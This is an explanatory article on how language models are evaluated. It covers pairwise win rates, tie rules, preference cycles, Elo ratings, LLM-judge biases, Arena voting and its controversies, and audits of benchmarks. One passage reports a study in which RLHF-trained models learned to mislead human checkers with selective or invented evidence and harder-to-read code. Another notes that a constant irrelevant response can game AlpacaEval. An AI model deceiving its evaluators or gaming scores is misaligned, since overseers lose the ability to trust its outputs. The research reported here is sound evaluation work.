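*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind with 805 prompts. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every prompt. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, sees the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself.

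Many other tests record each comparison as a win, a loss or a tie. Suppose a model has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses in 100 comparisons.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Only wins count | 40/100 | 40% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (40 + 15)/100 | 55% |
| Ties are left out | 40/70 | 57% |
| Wins and ties both count | 70/100 | 70% |

Under the last rule the opponent scores 60%, so both developers could truthfully report that their model did at least as well as the other in most comparisons.

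The number of ties also depends on the procedure. Evaluators often show the judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the verdict changes. An unstable judge therefore produces many ties, which makes the choice of rule for counting ties more important. That rule also affects how reliable the judges look. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed on 66% of all comparisons when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82% of those that neither judge called a tie.

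A win rate also discards the size of each win. Suppose model A's answer is slightly better than model B's on 60 of 100 prompts and badly wrong on the other 40. A wins 60% of the comparisons. But if a grader scored the answers out of 10, and A scored one point higher than B on each of the 60 prompts and six points lower on each of the 40, A's average would be 1.8 points lower than B's. Averaging the judge's probabilities, as AlpacaEval does, doesn't solve this, because a judge can be almost certain about a trivial improvement, which leaves little room for a higher probability when the improvement is large.

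### Cycles and ratings

Win rates can also fail to put models in order. In this example, a judge ranks the answers of three models on three prompts.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | A | B | C |
| Prompt 2 | B | C | A |
| Prompt 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. Each model therefore beats one rival 67% of the time and loses to the other 67% of the time. The judge's ranking is consistent within each prompt, and the cycle appears only when the verdicts are added up across prompts. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the general problem of combining pairwise preferences back at least to Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the eighteenth century.

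A leaderboard with a fixed baseline would hide the cycle. If B is the baseline, A scores 67%, B 50% and C 33%. If C is the baseline, B comes first and A last. If A is the baseline, C comes first and B last.

Evaluators can avoid a fixed baseline by comparing many pairs of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single rating. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the expected chance that A beats B is

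P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to about 64% expected wins, and a lead of 200 points to about 76%. The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that make the observed results most likely.

No set of ratings can reproduce a cycle, because A cannot be rated above B, B above C and C above A all at once. If all three pairs in the example play equally often, the fitted ratings are equal and predict a 50% win rate for every match, although the real figure is 67% or 33%. If A and C never meet, the model rates A about 240 points above C and predicts that A would win 80% of their matches, when A would actually win 33%. The ratings therefore depend on which pairs the evaluator compares.

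Such inconsistencies may be more than random noise around one true ranking, although researchers often treat them that way. Under a Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of the two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on choices made by language models, including choices in moral dilemmas. In every model and dataset, it found violations that independent noise around a single ranking could not explain.

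### How often judges' verdicts form cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles within single prompts, where a cycle means the judge's preferences are inconsistent. They used AlpacaEval's prompts and groups of three models, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

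With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts for three models of clearly different strength (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B) and on 8.5% for three closely matched models (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4). With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was between 21% and 23% for every group. Coin tosses would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A or the reverse) 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons when the order of the answers changed.

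When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the win rates were still not fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% against each other, yet GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68%. Small discrepancies like this affected the rankings. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. Between any two baselines, an average of 61% kept their rank. Exact rank is a strict test, though, because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as having moved.

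Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. With both methods adjusted for answer length, the tournament's ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.950 for ordinary AlpacaEval, but it took 190 pairings of models instead of 19. To save money, they propose pairing each new model in turn with models of similar estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model would need about 5 pairings instead of 19, and the resulting rankings were almost as good.

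A judge's preferences form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Even a low rate of cycles can affect many prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 30 documents written by eight systems. Between 33% and 50% of the documents, depending on the judge, had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three, so if cycles were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one cycle in 43% of documents. The cycles were unevenly spread. For one judge, 30% of the groups on the worst document formed cycles. Repairing the cycles hardly improved the overall ranking of the systems, so the cycles were mainly useful for identifying documents on which the judge was unreliable.

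Published rates of inconsistency vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions, counted only full cycles and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Other studies also count cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This result can be reasonable, because a judge may miss two small differences but detect their sum. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ties caused most of the violations it measured.

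### Removing contradictions from a judge's training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, so the small judge can learn the larger one's contradictions. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out such contradictions. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models and drew the verdicts for each question as a network, with an arrow between each pair of answers. If the verdict changed with the order of the answers, they drew arrows in both directions. Within each group of answers connected by loops, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

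With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on all the data, 64.3% of answers fell in a group with inconsistent preferences. Training the same model on the filtered data lowered this to 50.5%. Discarding 20% of the data at random had little effect, so the improvement did not come simply from using a smaller training set. These percentages are much higher than those of Xu and colleagues because they count every answer in an affected group and include loops that pass through ties.

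Agreement with human judgements rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but it would often be wrong.

### Order, length and the judge's own answers

Judges' preference for longer answers was one of the first biases researchers tried to correct. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's prompts as concisely as possible, then with as much detail as possible, and compared both sets with its ordinary answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed ones 64.3%. Changing one line of the prompt could therefore raise a model's win rate by many points.

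To correct for length, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = effect of the model + effect of the length difference + effect of the prompt

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This adjustment narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Xu and colleagues found a larger increase, from 0.81 to 0.95, with 20 models. They used a style-adjusted Arena ranking, which may explain part of the difference.

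*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction can only estimate the effect of length for a model that gives both long and short answers. If a model always writes long answers, the data can't be used to estimate how well it would do with shorter ones. Length can also be part of quality, since a concise answer may leave out something useful.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt could achieve an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on the similar Arena-Hard-Auto.

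Several studies have also reported that judges favour their own answers. This is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be the better one. Researchers therefore count how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is worse. But a model that got a question wrong may also be uncertain which answer is right, and could choose the wrong one whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments with a control for this. They replaced the judge's worse answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, and counted as self-preference only the difference in how often the judge chose each.

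This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B had given its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better, but it rated other models' wrong answers 7.6 points higher. On AlpacaEval, however, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. AlpacaEval's use of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge is therefore a possible source of bias, but the older studies probably overestimated the size of such effects.

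### Tests of newer judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). They changed one feature of a comparison and counted how many verdicts per 100 changed. To separate bias from random variation, they subtracted the number that changed when they sent the original prompt again.

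| Change to the comparison | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Say that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |

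The order of the answers now makes little difference to these judges. They used to favor longer answers but now penalize padding, even though they were instructed to ignore length. An evaluator who padded only the worse answers would miss this, because a judge that penalizes padding would still choose the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore recommend testing each change on both the better and the worse answer.

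The large figures for tone and citations are harder to interpret. In the tone tests, both original answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so an emotional rewrite may have made the better one less clear. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so a judge may have been right to mark them down. Without human verdicts on the same answers, it is impossible to tell how much of the judges' reaction was a mistake.

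The older biases also persist in some newer settings. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that process images as well as text. Their sensitivity to order varied widely, long answers biased them even more, and they tended to score their own outputs higher.

### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

A judge can instead read one answer at a time and score it. This removes the effect of answer order and prevents cycles within a prompt, because scores can always be ranked. It may also reduce the influence of style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and rewrote the judge's rejected answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when it scored each answer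 separately from 1 to 7.

In another test, the judges evaluated pairs of answers that followed all the formatting instructions equally well. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. Direct comparison thus produced wins based on differences in style. All four judges were Llama or Qwen models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. A low rate of changed preferences also doesn't prove accuracy, because a scale that gives most answers the same score hides real differences as well as irrelevant ones.

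Wang and colleagues found that a judge's scores often conflict with its own direct comparisons. For Llama-3.1-70B, scores on a five-point scale conflicted with direct comparisons in 23.3% of cases. Some of these conflicts come from the coarse scale, because they include cases where two answers got the same score but one won the comparison. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of deserving a 4 and a 40% chance of deserving a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both answers get a 4 if the judge reports the most likely score, but their average scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

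Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores on a finer scale and averaged them, weighted by probability, which reduced the conflicts to 14.9%. For comparisons, they added up the judge's probabilities from both answer orders instead of declaring a tie whenever the verdicts differed. A system that includes this method and a related one for breaking ties cut violations of consistent ordering from 15.2% to 4.4%. Letting the judge declare ties seems to increase inconsistency, as both Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found when their prompts allowed it.

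Scoring each response separately also has problems. Tripathi and colleagues note that raters may use the same scale differently and that scores given without a comparison can miss subtle differences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which pairwise comparisons tended to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgements. The evidence doesn't favour one method for every purpose. Comparisons are more useful for detecting small differences, but the evaluator has to make sure those differences matter.

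### Why an inconsistent judge can still rank models well

Comparisons are cheap enough to repeat many times. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical 2026 judge cost about $1.50 per 1,000 comparisons. At that price, a round-robin tournament between 20 models on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, would cost about $460. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models" too, which return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. These cost about one thirty-seventh as much, but the order of the answers biased all eight. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes that bias and doubles the cost.

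Repetition helps because many inconsistent verdicts concern answers of nearly equal quality. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that these verdicts do little damage to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two competitors are 100 Elo points apart, the stronger one is only 1.8 times as likely to win as to lose, so a reversed verdict is weak evidence about their order. At 400 points the stronger one is ten times as likely to win, and a reversal is much more informative.

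Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs. Despite having the same agreement rate, judges whose mistakes fell mostly on pairs with a large gap in quality produced much worse rankings than judges whose mistakes were evenly spread.

The researchers then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and compared the results with teachers' rankings. When they reversed the order of the texts in each pair, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text only 22% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across this test and a similar one with student essays, a judge's consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted the quality of its ranking much better (a correlation of 0.90) than its consistency on the closest pairs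 (0.25).

This defence is weakest at the top of a leaderboard, where the models are close together and readers most want to know which is better. Adding prompts also cannot correct a consistent bias. If a judge marks down emotional language, a model that writes emotionally will keep losing points, and more prompts will only make its low win rate look more certain. A panel of judges may not help much either, because Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

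## What human preference measures and where it disagrees

Evaluators who replace the model judge with people still have to decide how to add up the votes. Suppose people compare models A and B on ten prompts, with the same number of votes on each. On nine of the prompts, 51% prefer A's answer, and on the tenth only 10% do. A wins a majority on 90% of the prompts but receives only 46.9% of the votes, because (9 × 51 + 10)/10 = 46.9.

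Most people prefer A on 90% of the prompts, but the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers A on a randomly chosen prompt is 46.9%. A company that must pick one model for all its users, each with a different question, would therefore please slightly more of them with B.

A's 90% win rate is also sensitive to small changes in the votes. If two people in every hundred switched from A to B on each of the nine close prompts, A would win none of the ten, but its share of the votes would fall only to 45.1%. A's developer probably most needs to know why 90% of people rejected A's answer to the tenth prompt, and can't learn this from either figure.

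### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the results. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' verdicts. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than 5 million votes.

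Voting suits open-ended work such as wedding speeches and business plans, which have no answer key. The person who asked for the work is often the best judge of which draft is more useful. Visitors also bring new questions every day, while the questions in a fixed test stay the same. But the voters are whoever chooses to visit the site, and they can judge only what they notice.

The top models' scores are now very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report from the Chinese news site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first overall for 16–22 November 2026 with 1527 points, Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503, and Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. By the Elo formula, Carbon would win about 53% of its comparisons with Fable and 56% of those with Kimi K3.

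The ratings also depend on which votes the operators count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 a filter for repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and that another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, and two months later it added those votes to the ratings. These chats are longer and harder than the conversations behind the usual votes. Voters in them also favoured the answer on the left, and any model from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added terms to its formula to remove both biases.

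### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for length and formatting to the rating formula. Dubois and colleagues had already made a similar adjustment for length when the judges were models.

LMSYS measured the difference in length between two answers as a proportion of their combined length, (length A − length B)/(length A + length B). A 20-token difference therefore counts for much less between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33). LMSYS did the same for the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, then rescaled all four features so that their effects could be compared.

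Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit of length on the rescaled measure would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists had seemed appealing mostly because they appeared in longer answers.

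| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to label the tone of each conversation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. The number of emojis made almost no difference once the formula accounted for tone and formatting.

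Both analyses are observational, so they cannot separate padding from useful length. For example, LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Voters also respond to more than style. In a draft economics paper on LMArena, Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%.

### The Llama 4 episode

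When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, which was not the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model dropped in the ranking when Chen, Chiang and colleagues controlled for style and tone. The score of 1417 correctly summarized the votes, but it belonged to a different model from the one available to users.

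### Private testing and unequal data

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's policies favoured a few large companies. They combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its models to the site.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A developer could submit several unreleased versions under false names and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, one would have scored highest by luck. With 3,000 votes each, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would be rated about 13 points above its true rating on average.

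LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It put the boost from testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the boost disappears as new votes come in. It rejected a figure of more than 100 points because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

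LMArena is right that the boost from luck is modest and temporary. It also says that choosing a better version is a real improvement, which is true if the aim is to please the site's visitors. But a developer that uses visitors' votes to pick one of 27 versions may end up with the one whose style visitors like best, and new votes from the same kind of visitors won't correct for that.

The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. LMArena objected that they had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as an open model. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

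Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain in live voting. The experiment still shows that training on Arena's prompts can greatly improve results on similar ones.

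Singh and colleagues also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without notice, although its official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model collects no new votes, so its rating is based on older prompts and opponents. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena kept publishing results only for publicly available models and continued to allow multiple versions. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before its release, LMArena has labelled its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

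### Voters who become harder to please

Arena visitors who vote "both are bad" judge the answers against their own standards, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

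In 2024, voters increasingly rejected both models' answers, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

The increase also appeared when Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. They controlled for language, topic and difficulty labels, but the records contained no prompt text, and visitors may have started asking harder questions in ways the labels missed.

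Approval rates from different years are therefore hard to compare. Based on the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Someone tracking only that percentage would have concluded that the models had not improved. Evaluators can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the test. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each month's drift from other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

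### When approval rises and accuracy does not

People can also prefer a wrong answer because they have not noticed the mistake. Researchers can measure this on tasks that have an answer key, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, both far weaker than today's. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually using a second model that predicts their approval.

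One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. The researchers trained this model in two ways, rewarding it for high scores either from a predictor based on Arena votes or from one based on judgements of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check a program by running their own tests. The researchers rewarded this model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

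| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but people became worse at spotting the mistakes. Training with the reward based on Arena votes raised the share of wrong answers to the reading questions that people accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people wrote. The raters might have caught more of these errors with more than three minutes per reply, but an ordinary user may spend even less time.

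*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Newer platforms are starting to collect the data needed to check whether this holds for current models. *DSArena* (2026), for example, asks people to compare complete data-analysis reports without knowing which model wrote them, and records their reasons along with measurements of how each analysis ran.

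### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

A person's preference also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. In an early experiment in *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of human judgement on answers from Alpaca-7B: scores from 1 to 7 for each answer alone, and comparisons of pairs, in which a person chose the better answer or called them equal. Preferences derived from the scores conflicted with the direct comparisons in 58% of 500 cases. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged answers in the same two ways, the figure was 59.4%.

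This count includes mild conflicts, such as two answers that got the same score although one won the direct comparison. People also disagreed with one another when they used the same method, so some of the 58% is ordinary disagreement. But the choice of method changed which of two systems looked better. Both systems drew several answers from Alpaca and used a model to pick the best one, trained on comparisons in one system and on scores in the other. The table gives each system's lead over plain Alpaca when people judged the results.

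| How people judged | Lead of the system trained on comparisons | Lead of the system trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Separate scores | 4 points | 5 points |

The difference in the second row is small, but an evaluator who used only direct comparisons would have found a clear winner. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people focus on different qualities with each method. In one of their examples, people scored the more informative answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together.

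### How far people agree with each other and with model judges

A model judge can be expected to match human votes only about as often as people match each other. Bansal and colleagues checked the majority verdict of three people on 500 comparisons against a fourth person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The fourth person's agreement with the majority was only 62.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was nearly as high at 60.5%.

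When raters often disagree, it is hard to say that a voter was wrong. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in human evaluation, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Some of its examples involve factual errors, which voters should not have rewarded. On matters of taste, though, its staff have no more authority than the person who wrote the prompt.

Model judges and human raters can also differ in a consistent direction. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The model judge rated the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the language model's feedback higher. The researchers interpret this as a bias by the judge towards its own work. The gap alone cannot rule out a human bias in the other direction, because there is no correct score to check against.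 Either way, the choice of judge affects how well the teaching assistants appear to do.

A model trained to predict votes can come much closer to the human ranking. Arena now uses one, trained on millions of votes, to give new models a provisional score within an hour. Arena trained a version on votes up to April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and it picked the higher-scoring of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart. This is good evidence that it predicts what Arena's visitors will prefer. Presumably it also scores long answers higher, as visitors do, and Arena has to keep retraining it because preferences change.

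### Comparing AI work with a professional's

Experts can compare a model's work with a professional's instead of with another model's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built for OpenAI from the work of people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience; 220 of the tasks are public. The paper reported in October 2025 that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and that models did better with more reasoning, more background on the task and better supporting software.

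The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and reports the share on which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

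"At least as good" counts ties in the model's favour, and a model would have to be well above the level of a typical professional to get a perfect score. If two equally skilled people did the same projects and experts rated their work equal on 20% of them, each person's work would be at least as good as the other's 60% of the time.

Each result is judged against one particular person's work rather than an answer key, so such a rate doesn't measure accuracy. Careless professional work is easier to beat, and a usable result can still lose to excellent work. The other 58.7% of Fable's projects could therefore include both near misses and useless files. The rate also doesn't measure general preference, because the evaluator has a client's request and a finished piece of human work to judge against, while an Arena visitor chooses between two AI answers and can pick whichever is more pleasant to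 read.

The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same models. Fable 5.2 entered Arena's overall table with 1503 points, and IT之家 had listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1507 in the week before, so voters rated the two about equally. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Anthropic reports about 21% for Opus, roughly half of Fable's rate. Many everyday prompts may be easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by taste, while a long freelance project offers many more chances to fail. A user could reasonably treat the two models as equals for chat but has good reason to choose Fable for finished freelance work.

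## What audits of benchmarks in use have found

Arena and the Remote Labor Index both rely on people to judge a model's work, which is unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found human ratings in only 13% of them.

The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened them down to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 by hand and answered 21 questions about each one, covering what the benchmark's creators wanted to measure, the tasks and metric they used, and the claims they made.

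| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a reference answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers could not easily tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

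The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review counts every article once, so a benchmark that nobody uses has the same weight as MMLU. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure only the skill they are meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output such as JSON. They advise evaluators to test formatting separately, let the model retry after a formatting failure, and check any answer extractor for errors and bias. If a reasoning test also requires background knowledge, they suggest testing that knowledge first and adjusting the scores.

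GSM8K's creators wanted to measure reasoning, but the word problems also require arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. If another evaluator does not provide one, the two scores would measure different things. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would work out.

Eriksson and colleagues reviewed criticism of benchmarks rather than the benchmarks themselves. They started from well-cited critical papers, followed the citations in both directions, and collected about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half from 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine areas, including poor documentation, commercial incentives and the gaming of results. Their review can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are, because papers that found no problems weren't eligible.

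### A bias test that rewards careful reading

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by researchers at Stanford, the University of Michigan, Microsoft and elsewhere, draws on psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which test safety.

BBQ, one of the safety benchmarks, is a multiple-choice test of social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model that chooses John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the question can't be answered from the passage. A biased model that is good at detecting such questions would get full marks.

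Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This suggests that BBQ accuracy does not mainly measure bias. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a developer could report an improvement in bias when its model has improved only at reading comprehension.

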